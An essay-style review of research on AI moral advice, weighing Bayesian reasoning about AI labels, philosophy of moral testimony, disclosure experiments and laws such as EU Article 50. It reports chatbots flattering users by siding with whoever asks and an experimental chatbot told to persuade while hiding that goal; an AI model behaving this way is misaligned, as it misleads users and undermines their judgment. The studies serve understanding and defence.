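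### What a listener could learn from the label

An AI label should change the man's conclusion only if it changes his estimate of how often the adviser affirms people who were in the right or people who were in the wrong. Suppose he thinks a stranger would affirm 90% of people in the right and 20% of people in the wrong. If a stranger tells him "you were right", he should be 82% confident that he was. If he knows how often chatbots affirm people who were in the wrong, learning that the "stranger" was a chatbot should lower his confidence to 64%.

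If he wrongly assumes that chatbots are as discerning as strangers, it follows from that assumption that he should stay at 82% when he sees the label. If he had thought the reply came from a friend who always takes his side, the label should raise his confidence from 50% to 64%.

So we need to know what people believed about the two advisers before calling a zero label effect irrational. When Landes and colleagues compared human and AI labels, their 189 participants rated the reliability of moral advice at 57.6 out of 100 for a man with a PhD in philosophy and 51.1 for ChatGPT. A gap that small would justify only a small discount on ChatGPT's advice. The experiment could not have detected such a discount, because the advice had an influence of 13 to 15 points and the margin of error on the label effect was about 11.

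Some people do have grounds to discount a machine's advice more heavily. Cheng and colleagues point out that users trust and prefer sycophantic models, which leaves companies little incentive to fix them. A listener who knows this should expect more flattery from a commercial chatbot than from a stranger with nothing to sell. Being told only that the adviser is an AI doesn't give a listener this information.

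### Advice that flips

ChatGPT's early trolley advice contradicted itself from one conversation to the next. If an adviser recommends the sacrifice half the time when the sacrifice is right and half the time when it is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.5, or 1, so its recommendation should not change anyone's judgment, whether it is attributed to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser.

In the pooled bridge results, advice of this kind still had an influence of 46 points under ChatGPT's name. That remaining influence matters more here than the 11 points the label may have removed. The participants may have been reasonable to listen. Each saw only one answer and had no way of knowing that the opposite one existed, and some may have found its argument worth considering. They needed to know that the adviser was inconsistent, which they could not have learned from its name.

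The same goes for a chatbot whose verdict depends on the wording of the question. The man can test for this as Klem and Peters did, by telling the story again from the other side. If the chatbot now clears his sister too, he should disregard its first verdict. Passing the test proves less than failing it, since an adviser can be consistently wrong.

### Many answers, one opinion

Agreement between advisers is strong evidence when they make their mistakes independently. If three independent advisers, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.76, all told the man he was right, he could multiply the ratios to get about 5.5, which would raise his confidence that he was right from 50% to 85%.

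He can't get there by asking one chatbot three times. If it sided with him because of how he told the story, it will probably do so again, and if it always repeats its verdict, three affirmations give him no more evidence than one. Repetition averages out random variation, so it can show which answer the model usually gives, but it can't remove an error the model makes every time. Switching to another company's chatbot may also help less than he hopes, because Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy widespread across the models they tested.

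When millions of people put their moral questions to the same model, its errors spread more widely than those of one bad human adviser. Suppose the man asks three friends about the quarrel, and all three have privately consulted the chatbot he used. The four opinions he hears in his favour may all be the chatbot's. A label would be useful here even if chatbots were as reliable as people, because he would know not to count the same opinion more than once. But the label would have to name the model, and his friends would have to pass it on.

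The loss extends beyond a single disagreement. McGrath (2023), summarizing her book *Moral Knowledge*, argues that people can test and improve their moral judgment by comparing their views with those of others in their community. The comparison is less informative if the others took their views from the same source. Landes and colleagues cite Fileva's *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (2022) for the related objection that people who defer contribute less of their own to the moral community.

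### Should anyone take moral testimony?

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to treat a moral verdict like a weather forecast, as the calculation so far has done. Howell observes that nobody minds depending on Google Maps to get around New York, then imagines Google Morals, an app that answers any moral question. He thinks something is wrong with relying on it, even if moral questions have true answers and some people know them.

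Hills made an influential case against such reliance in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Her example is Eleanor, who enjoys meat but begins to have doubts about eating it and asks a trustworthy friend. The friend says eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it without thinking further. Eleanor may have gained knowledge, but in Hills's view she lacks *moral understanding*. Hills (2013) describes this understanding in *Moral Testimony* as a set of abilities, such as explaining in your own words why something is wrong and working out what to say about a similar case. People develop these abilities mainly through practice. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to has done the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

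McGrath shares the concern about understanding and adds that moral expertise is hard to check. We can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but we usually have to check a moral adviser against our own moral judgment, so we tend to credit unusual moral insight to people who agree with us. A chatbot that agrees with everybody may therefore seem insightful to each user whether or not it is.

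*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) replies that people take moral testimony all the time and are often right to. In one example, a couple wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding. They stand to gain if the answer is yes, so they ask a friend who doesn't. Telling them to think harder for themselves would be poor advice, because self-interest could distort their thinking just as easily the second time. Sliwa thinks Eleanor's mistake was to rely on one friend about a controversial question, when an equally sensible friend might have told her the opposite. Relying on one art expert about a disputed Monet would be the same mistake.

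Sliwa also answers the problem about experts. If we needed an independent check before trusting anyone's moral judgment, we couldn't trust our own either. We need only some reason to think that this person is reliable on this question. Howell adds that we can test advisers on matters we judge well and then rely on them for others.

*Moral Deference*, apparently a draft of Enoch's *A defense of moral deference* (2014), goes further and argues that deferring is sometimes a duty because, other things being equal, we ought to minimize our risk of doing wrong. If a woman would judge her brother's situation correctly 70% of the time and an adviser would 90% of the time, deferring cuts her risk of wronging him from 30% to 10%. If she insisted on her own judgment, her brother would bear the extra risk.

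For Hills, an adviser's reliability doesn't settle whether we should accept its moral verdicts. *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (Hills 2015) contrasts being told how much a tax rise would bring in with being told that it is morally wrong. We would accept the revenue figure after checking the speaker's credentials, but we would ask for reasons for the moral claim. If people can make up their own minds properly, she argues, someone else's bare verdict is "the wrong kind of reason" for a moral judgment. Sliwa's best answer is that an adviser can also supply the reasons, so taking testimony may be how a person comes to understand.

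The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. McGrath accepts that deference can be appropriate and can give people moral knowledge. Hills calls it less than ideal but not always unacceptable, and compares people with poor moral judgment to people who can't stop at one glass of wine and so shouldn't try. Sliwa seems right about the couple planning their wedding, who need an answer and have good reason to doubt themselves. Hills's concern is a stronger objection to asking habitually, since people who never practise moral judgment are unlikely to get better at it.

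On either view, it matters little whether the adviser is a machine. If Hills is right, a bare verdict should rarely settle a moral question for a capable adult, whoever gives it. On Sliwa's view, the man needs an adviser who doesn't share his bias. A sycophantic chatbot has no stake in his quarrel but still favors his side, so it is a poor choice for the same reason a devoted friend is. Sliwa would not trust a single adviser, human or machine, on a controversial question like the bridge dilemma, on which people are about evenly split.

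### Artificial moral advisers

Some philosophers have proposed machines that would deserve more trust than this. Giubilini and Savulescu described an "artificial moral advisor" in 2018, before ChatGPT existed. They modelled it on the *ideal observer*, an imaginary judge who is impartial and fully informed, but it would also take account of the user's own values.

That feature answers part of the objection to Google Morals. Howell finds it less troubling to ask a priest how your own values apply to a hard case than to adopt a new value because the priest holds it. An adviser that worked from the user's principles would be giving the first kind of help. It might also supply the impartiality that Sliwa's couple wanted. Current chatbots are far from this design if they side with whoever is asking.

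Landes and colleagues argue that chatbots in particular deserve no deference, because language models produce statistically likely text without any commitment to truth, although the reasons in the text may still be good ones. But a source can be good evidence without a commitment to truth. A thermometer's reading is good evidence because it varies with the temperature, and a chatbot's verdict would be good evidence if it varied in the same way with who was in the wrong.

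The stronger reply is that people have tested thermometers against something other than opinion. Cheng and colleagues had to rely on Reddit's judgment of who was in the wrong to measure how often chatbots affirm wrongdoers, so they faced McGrath's difficulty too. It is much harder to show that an adviser is good, though such tests can still expose a bad one, since an adviser that backs both sides of the same quarrel fails on any moral view.

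Landes and colleagues also worry that users will lose the ability to judge for themselves. More accurate advice would not remove that danger and might increase it, because people would have less reason to disagree. People can come to depend on human advisers too, but few friends are available at any hour for every question. Listeners therefore have a reason to care that the adviser is a machine even if its advice is excellent.

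Another proposal would address this worry with a machine that acts like Socrates, questioning users about their reasons and leaving the conclusion to them. Users would exercise the abilities Hills describes, and because they would take little on trust, it would matter less that the questions came from a machine. But the designers would probably have to withhold the machine's own verdict, because in the laptop experiment a recommendation alone was enough to shift people's answers.

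## Which disclosures do reduce a machine's influence?

Telling people that a chatbot is trying to change their minds can weaken its influence far more than telling them it is a chatbot. The evidence comes mainly from one large experiment on political persuasion, by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. General warnings about AI have had mixed results. On moral questions, changing what the chatbot says has had more effect than any notice placed above its response.

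### One chatbot, three notices

An *identity disclosure* tells people only that they are dealing with an AI. An *intent disclosure* tells them what the AI's operator has instructed it to achieve. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared the two in a study of 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect.

Each participant rated one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and then rated it again. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. All participants read that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

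One group of participants saw no notice. A second saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and an explanation that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot, not a person. They had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and banners repeated the message throughout the chat. The third group's card also gave the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal. A highlighted box began, "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen.

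| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position | Openly disagreed during the chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 7.5% |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 points | 15.5% |

After adjustment for people's starting attitudes, the AI label made a difference of only 0.06 points, and the equivalence test ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points. That is a wide margin, equal to 29% of the shift without a notice. But the lower end of the 90% interval corresponds to a loss of only about 16% of that shift, so a loss of a fifth, as in the pooled trolley results, is unlikely here. However, nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label was only a reminder.

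The intent disclosure cut the shift by 6.8 points compared with no notice (95% interval 4.4 to 9.2), or between about a third and three-quarters of the chatbot's influence. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies, though the statistical method pulls each policy's estimate towards the average.

Only 79% of the third group could recall the disclosure afterwards. Assuming it had no effect on the rest, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced the shift by 8.6 points among those who recalled it. That is about two-thirds of the shift in the group that saw only the AI label.

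People who had read the chatbot's instructions still moved 6.3 points toward its position on average. No comparison group had a conversation about something else, so some of that shift may come from rating the same policy twice. If so, the chatbot kept less than half of its influence.

### Why purpose matters more than identity

*Persuasion knowledge*, a theory Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out in 1994, concerns what people know about how others try to persuade them and how to respond. For example, someone who learns that a friendly stranger praising a phone earns commission on it will probably hear the praise differently. On this theory, a disclosure should matter when it reveals something new to people about the speaker's purpose, which the words "AI generated" do not.

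People who saw the intent disclosure were 0.71 points more aware, on a seven-point scale, that the chatbot had tried to persuade them than people who saw only the AI label. They also found it more manipulative, felt colder towards it and reported arguing against it more in their heads. They were not noticeably angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so they did not resist the chatbot by leaving early.

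Participants answered these questions after giving their final rating, so those who had held firm may have described themselves as more critical than they were. Their chat messages are better evidence because participants wrote them before that rating. Twice as many people openly disagreed with the chatbot after the intent disclosure, although most people in every group never did.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found a similar reaction when they warned Americans that ChatGPT was biased. Their strongest warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other party, and it cut ChatGPT's influence by 28%. A milder warning, which mentioned only that the training data leaned towards the other party, cut it by 23%. Both worked significantly better than a general notice that AI systems may be biased and are not definitive sources. People who saw the strongest warning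 wrote and argued more.

These warnings described a political slant, not an instruction to persuade. But like the intent disclosure, they indicated which way the adviser might sway people, which a general notice leaves out.

### What the intent disclosure doesn't settle

The intent disclosure combined several pieces of information, and the experiment can't separate their effects. People may have reacted mostly to learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal. A campaign whose chatbot argued its case openly would have no such instruction to disclose, so its notice might have less effect.

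People who have just read that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion may also be reluctant to admit that it did. The outcome was a rating on a screen, so some of the apparent resistance could be this reluctance. The effect of repetition is also uncertain, because each participant saw the notice for only one conversation and regular users might stop reading it.

An intent disclosure also depends on the operator's honesty. A campaign could describe its persuader as a neutral guide, and people might then trust it more than they would with no disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

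Halving a chatbot's influence doesn't necessarily improve people's judgment. An automated check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate, so the notice mostly weakened the effect of true information. People had some reason to be less persuaded, because an advocate can mislead by choosing which true facts to mention, but nobody knows whether half was the right amount. The drawback is clearer in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, where ChatGPT was correcting views that most economists reject and the warnings made people more likely to keep those views.

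For moral advice, the biggest gap in this evidence is that none of the conversations was about a participant's own conduct. The researchers instead chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive. A chatbot usually sides with a man who asks whether he was wrong to shout at his sister, which gives him little to argue with. In the UK experiment, people who already supported the policy argued against the chatbot less than opponents did. An intent disclosure might therefore protect people less from a chatbot that takes their side.

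The chatbot in the sycophancy-warning experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues was explicitly instructed to take the user's side, but the banners did not reveal this. Researchers could easily test the effect of showing users those instructions. This disclosure would help less with ordinary chatbots, whose training can make them sycophantic without any instruction to flatter.

### Warnings about bias and flattery

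Warnings did not reduce the influence of AI writing assistants in an experiment reported in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the researchers' writing app, which suggested phrases slanted towards one side of a debate. In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. Those who saw suggestions in favour of the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. The suggestions shifted opinion more than a list of the same arguments did, and they affected even the roughly 30% of people who never accepted one.

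The second experiment tested warnings with 1,097 people, who had given their opinions weeks earlier. Each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers told some of them about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in their opinions.

It is unclear why these warnings failed when the intent disclosure worked. People who write with an assistant may have no opponent to resist, because they are making the argument themselves. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside each biased suggestion. That would fit the UK banners, which stayed in view throughout the chat, but the sycophancy warnings also stayed in view and had no detectable effect on people's verdicts.

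*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that writers relied less on an AI after learning that it might hold certain values. Relying on it less may not be enough to prevent its influence, however, because the biased suggestions also swayed people who never accepted one.

Warnings about flattery seem to work no better in politics than in private quarrels. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Ibrahim and colleagues report that Marvel and Ju (2026), in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions.

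A sycophancy warning does tell people which way the chatbot is biased, so knowing the direction can't be all that matters. People may mind a bias less when it favors them. They have a motive to resist a chatbot if they read that it is biased against their party, but to keep listening if they read that it may be too kind to them.

A warning might not fully protect even a user without that motive. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) models users who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that warning these simulated users did not fully prevent the spiraling. This could happen in real life if a chatbot flatters people by leaving out inconvenient facts, because a user who knows that it does this still doesn't know what the missing facts are.

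### Teaching people how chatbots fail

A short lesson can make people warier of a chatbot without helping them tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Half of the answers were wrong. Beforehand, 17 of the students read a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The other 19 spent about four minutes reading a longer text that also covered how it generates answers, where it goes wrong and how to use it well.

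| Text | Correct answers adopted | Wrong answers adopted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction | 81% | 56% | 25 points |
| Full lesson | 63% | 49% | 14 points |

The lesson made students significantly more likely to reject correct answers (p = 0.025). They also adopted fewer wrong answers, but that difference was not significant. The sample was tiny, and the published figures imply a 95% interval from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the lesson could have halved the rate at which students adopted wrong answers or increased it. The lesson may also have taught too little, since students who read it did not feel significantly better informed about ChatGPT's limitations than those who didn't.

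Longer or more specific teaching may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop improved how pupils used a chatbot in a science task. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021) in which a short text explaining that an AI did worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance on it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of tissue samples with help from a biased AI and then without it. A warning that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to pick up its bias.

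Simply urging people to distrust an AI can backfire. Peters and Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI that got worse as the task went on. According to TRR 318, the German research centre where they work, calls for scepticism tended to worsen performance.

All of these tasks had right answers, so the researchers could check whether people had become better at telling good advice from bad or only more suspicious. Researchers have no such answers for most moral questions, so they could easily mistake a lesson that made people ignore good moral advice for a success.

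### Changing the adviser

Developers can also change the adviser instead of warning people about it. Cheng and colleagues had people discuss real quarrels in live chats with a chatbot. Replacing an affirming chatbot with a critical one made people less sure that they had been right, and this effect was about three times the largest effect the sycophancy warnings could plausibly have had.

Those chats tested how changing the adviser affects moral judgment, but they don't show that the critical chatbot gave better advice. It took the other side as consistently as the affirming one took the user's, so it would have misled anyone who was in the right. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) also studied sycophancy in questions of value. They describe a trade-off between confidence and competence in moral reasoning with AI, and recommend "calibrated friction", which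 means challenging users to a suitable degree instead of always agreeing.

A chatbot could instead set out both sides and decline to give a verdict. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared this kind of neutral chatbot with a sycophantic one, and two of its studies added a third that challenged users. This design can separate the effect of affirmation from that of criticism, which Cheng and colleagues' experiments could not. But the paper measured how people felt about their relationships, not whether they thought they had been right.

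Little is still known about how withholding a verdict affects people's moral judgments. Krügel and colleagues did not test the later answers in which ChatGPT declined to take sides on the trolley problem. Withholding a verdict should at least remove the influence that a bare recommendation had in the laptop experiment. But people often take neutral wording as approval, and someone who reads a balanced account of their own quarrel may notice only the half that favours them.

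Ibrahim and colleagues propose a chatbot that asks users questions to help them think a situation through before it responds to their view. They have not tested this on moral judgments. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues tested a different technique, which turns the user's statement into a question before the model answers it. For example, "I was right to shout at her" might become "Was I right to shout at her?" This reduced sycophancy more than instructing the model not to be sycophantic, but the researchers measured the model's replies, not their effect on readers.

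Users may not welcome a less flattering adviser. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with versions made more objective or more sycophantic, using everyday tasks. On average, users rated the objective version 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the ordinary one. They became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the ordinary one. Good advice should sometimes make people less confident, but losing confidence may also send them back to a chatbot that agrees with them.

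*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found little evidence that market forces or users' choices push companies towards more distorting sycophancy. In its experiment, advice from an ordinary, measurably sycophantic model made people's choices more alike on average, and more accurate where there was a right answer. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this convergence. The paper allows that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are at stake, and cites Cheng and colleagues' work on personal conflicts as a possible example.

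## Do laws that require AI disclosure protect people's judgment?

Laws that make chatbots identify themselves probably do little to protect the judgment of people who already know they are talking to a machine. They may do more when a bot passes as human, but researchers have tested that case less. Most of these laws also have other aims, such as preventing deception, and the argument for those aims doesn't depend on whether a label weakens a machine's influence.

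### Rules about conversation

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has separate rules for conversation and published content. For conversation, its first paragraph says providers, meaning those who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but did not change the substance of the disclosure duties, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

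The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Under the guidelines, one prominent notice before the first interaction, such as a banner reading "You are interacting with an AI system", will usually be enough. A clause in the terms and conditions would not be enough, nor would calling the chatbot an "assistant". The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

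The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions, conversations with children or people in distress, and advice on health, law or money. Moral advice isn't on the list, but a man who is distressed after shouting at his sister and turns to a chatbot might well qualify.

Providers don't have to tell people they are dealing with an AI when that is obvious, but the Commission applies this exception only where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a chatbot open to the general public generally does not, because children and other vulnerable people may use it. On this reading, ChatGPT needs a notice even if 98% of its users would know what it was without one.

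In the United States, most of the rules come from the states, and the best known ones cover *companion chatbots*, which simulate human companionship. The table compares two of these rules with the EU rule.

| Law | Who must disclose | What they must disclose | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people | That the person is dealing with an AI | By the first interaction, with reminders in riskier settings |
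| New York's 2025 companion law | Operators of AI companions | That the user is not talking to a human | At the start, then at least every three hours in a continuing conversation |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | That the chatbot is artificial and not human | Whenever a reasonable person could take it for a human; always for known minors, with a reminder at least every three hours |

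According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, breaking the New York law can cost an operator up to $15,000 a day. The core duties in California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, and operators must begin annual reports to the state in July 2027. Besides requiring disclosure, both laws require operators to respond to signs that a user is suicidal. Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* lists laws in Maine and Utah against passing chatbots off as human, and one in Illinois that bars AI systems from conducting therapy with clients.

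New York has since gone further for children with S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law mainly bans features rather than requiring disclosure. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it prohibits 12 categories of unsafe feature for users under 18 and makes companies check users' ages. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of the version that passed both houses, a companion chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, present its output as personal opinion, or engage in flattery or sycophancy. Violations can bring a penalty of up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

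### Rules about published content

Two other parts of Article 50 apply to what AI systems produce. Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect but people normally can't see. Organizations that use AI professionally, which the Act calls *deployers*, must add a visible label to every deepfake and to every AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The label must be there when someone first encounters the content.

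A text needs no visible label if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission says this review must include checking the facts, and that correcting spelling doesn't count. Fines for breaking any part of Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

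Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. That deadline has passed, so all of Article 50 now applies. The Commission announced a voluntary code in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). It gives practical steps for the marks and labels but doesn't cover the notice that a chatbot must give its users. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that, under the code, providers should generally use several layers of marking. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has explained how it will mark text from its model Claude.

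China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, place duties on more parties. Services that generate content must add a hidden mark to the file's metadata and, where the content could confuse the public, a visible label. People who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must check for the hidden marks and tell readers when a post is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated. The EU's AI Act does not require platforms that only carry other people's content to label it, though the Commission encourages platforms to preserve existing labels.

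Under these rules, a machine's moral advice can still reach someone without a label in several ways. Suppose the man asks a friend about the quarrel, and the friend pastes in ChatGPT's answer as his own. The friend must be told that he is using an AI, but he has no duty to tell the man, because the Act exempts personal use and the message is private. A newspaper could also print a machine's advice column without a label if an editor had reviewed it properly. Under the guidelines, the conversation rule also doesn't cover text auto-completion, although slanted suggestions from a writing assistant shifted people's opinions in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues.

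### What the rules are for

The European Commission says Article 50 is meant, among other things, to reduce impersonation, fraud and manipulation, help people make better-informed decisions, and increase trust in information. For chatbots, it also says a notice should help people avoid overreliance and "calibrate their trust". Experiments on influence can test whether a notice does this, but they are much less relevant to the other purposes.

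If the woman who knows about her sister-in-law's affair tells the whole story to an online counsellor, then discovers that the counsellor was a chatbot, she may feel deceived even if the advice was excellent. She told a family secret to a company's software because she thought a person was listening. Experimental evidence that knowing the truth would not have changed her verdict would not address that complaint.

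Disclosure also lets people choose their adviser. In the Ethicist experiment, 72.6% of people who had to pick an adviser before seeing any advice chose the human expert. They could act on that preference only because they knew which adviser was human. Some may have misjudged the quality of a machine's advice, since readers who didn't know the source rated it about as highly as the expert's. But people can have other reasons to want a human. A counsellor may owe them confidentiality or answer to a professional body, and a friend may keep caring how things turn out.

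Tracing content is a separate aim. The machine-readable marks are meant to help researchers, platforms and authorities find out where a text or video came from, and they could do so without any reader noticing them. Tracing is useful when a campaign publishes thousands of messages under invented names, because no single message would reveal how many came from the same machine. Whether the marks work depends on how well they survive editing and copying, which experiments on persuasion can't measure.

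### Does disclosure weaken influence?

The evidence suggests that disclosure does little to protect the judgment of people who knowingly use a chatbot. In the UK experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, and a notice modelled on Article 50 made almost no difference. In the sycophancy experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a plain AI banner had no detectable effect.

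Defenders of disclosure can reply that this is the wrong test. A notice is most informative when a bot passes as human, and experiments on people who already suspect a machine provide little evidence about that case. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr themselves make a similar point about social media feeds, where readers may not know who or what produced a post.

Experiments that compare an AI label with a human one more closely resemble the case of a hidden bot. In the pooled trolley results, attributing the advice to ChatGPT instead of a moral adviser reduced its influence by about a fifth. In the COVID-19 experiment by Ballot and colleagues, the reduction was about 43%, though uneven exclusions may have inflated it. Other such comparisons found no significant difference.

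A notice does almost nothing where nearly everyone already knows the source. But if a bot passes as human with 80% of the people it talks to, a notice would lower its average influence by 16% using the trolley figure, or 34% using the COVID-19 figure. This rough illustration shows how the same law could be nearly useless for ChatGPT but worthwhile for a bot posing as a neighbour. It assumes that people respond to a supposed neighbour as they did to the supposed experts, students and journalists in the experiments. Someone posing as a fellow parent or fellow victim may start with more influence, and so lose more when exposed.

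A notice could also reduce a bot's influence by making people leave, an effect most experiments can't measure. If a quarter of users closed the window when they saw the notice, the bot's total influence would fall by roughly a quarter, even if it persuaded everyone else just as much. People seem more likely to leave when a notice reveals a hidden bot than when they have deliberately opened a chatbot.

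Those with the most to gain from hiding a bot are also the least likely to obey a disclosure law. Article 50 covers open-source systems, and a company that modifies one and offers it under its own name becomes responsible for the notice, but a fraudster can take the same model and remove the notice. The law is therefore more likely to help with a business that gives its customer service bot a human name and photograph than with a foreign influence campaign. If regulators do catch an operator, they can punish the missing notice without having to prove that the bot changed anyone's mind.

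A notice may weaken a machine's influence without helping people trust it more when it is right and less when it is wrong. If it only identifies the source as a machine, it can't help people tell when the advice is right unless they already know what kinds of mistake the machine makes. In the Chinese experiment on health posts, an AI label made true posts less credible and false posts more credible. The problem is worse for moral advice, because people seldom find out afterwards whether it was good.

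### What disclosure costs

An AI label can make people learn less from accurate information. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 US adults four health messages on topics such as melanoma and the safe use of antibiotics. The messages were real posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, and as far as the researchers knew, no AI had helped make them. Some people saw a label on each post saying that an AI had generated or edited it. Others saw a label saying that no AI was involved, or no label at all. A final group was told only after seeing all four posts that an AI had generated them.

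Telling people up front about the AI reduced what they learned by 17% and made the messages less credible. It also made the CDC seem less trustworthy and expert, but telling them later hurt both impressions more and made the agency seem less transparent. People who were not told about the AI did not suspect it.

Since the posts were identical, their quality can't explain the loss. Readers may have paid less attention or dismissed what they read. Either would be a problem for a public health agency. Learning less from false or manipulative messages would be a benefit, but Long and colleagues did not test any. They also did not test chatbots or moral advice, so a notice above a chat may not have the same effect.

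Their results also show why some organizations would stay silent if the law let them. An organization that labels its messages loses trust at once, while one that hides its use of AI loses trust only if someone finds out. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The transparency dilemma* that individuals who disclosed using AI were also trusted less. A friend who admits that ChatGPT helped with his advice may therefore lose some trust that he would have kept by hiding it, unless he was caught. Voluntary disclosure puts honest people at a disadvantage, which is an argument for making it compulsory, but a compulsory rule has the same flaw if enforcement is weak.

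Readers may also trust unlabeled content more than they should. Suppose that an AI wrote 50 of every 100 posts on a site, and that 30 of those 50 carry a label. Of the 70 unlabeled posts, an AI wrote 20, or 29%. A missing label makes it more likely that a human wrote the post, but a reader who treats it as proof would be wrong about those 20.

Research on fact-checking suggests that labeling some text as AI-written could make unlabeled text seem more trustworthy. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. The effect might be weaker for AI labels, since they are not warnings that something is false. But even full compliance would not remove the problem, because human-written text can also be wrong, and in Europe AI-written text needs no visible label once an editor has reviewed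 it.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue that repeated reminders may harm distressed users. Someone who feels that a chatbot is the only one listening might feel more alone each time they read a notice that nobody is there. This is plausible because people in several experiments felt less heard when they believed an AI had replied. But the constant AI banner in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues barely changed how people rated the chatbot, although those participants were discussing an ordinary conflict for eight turns rather than depending on a companion for months.

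The laws require the most reminders for some of the users Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about. New York and California set a three-hour interval, and the European Commission recommends periodic reminders for people in distress or at risk of dependence. The Commission also warns against notices so frequent that people stop noticing them. A regulator could try pairing the reminder with something useful, such as a helpline number or a suggestion to call a friend, but researchers would have to test whether that removes the harm. An initial notice is easier to defend because it prevents a false belief from forming and doesn't interrupt someone during a crisis.

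### Disclosing the machine's purpose

A rule meant to weaken undue influence could require operators to disclose a chatbot's purpose. In the UK experiment, revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions roughly halved its influence. For a political campaign's chatbot, the notice would need to name the sponsor, state the position the chatbot will argue for and disclose any instruction to hide that aim.

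European law already requires something similar for political advertisements, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from it. Regulation (EU) 2024/900 requires these advertisements to be labelled as such and to include their sponsor's name. Advertisers who use personal data to target people must also explain how they chose whom to target. The regulation doesn't govern chatbots, but the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 take a small step in the same direction. Under the guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings, should disclose on whose behalf they are acting. People then know whose interests the machine serves, but not what it has been told to achieve.

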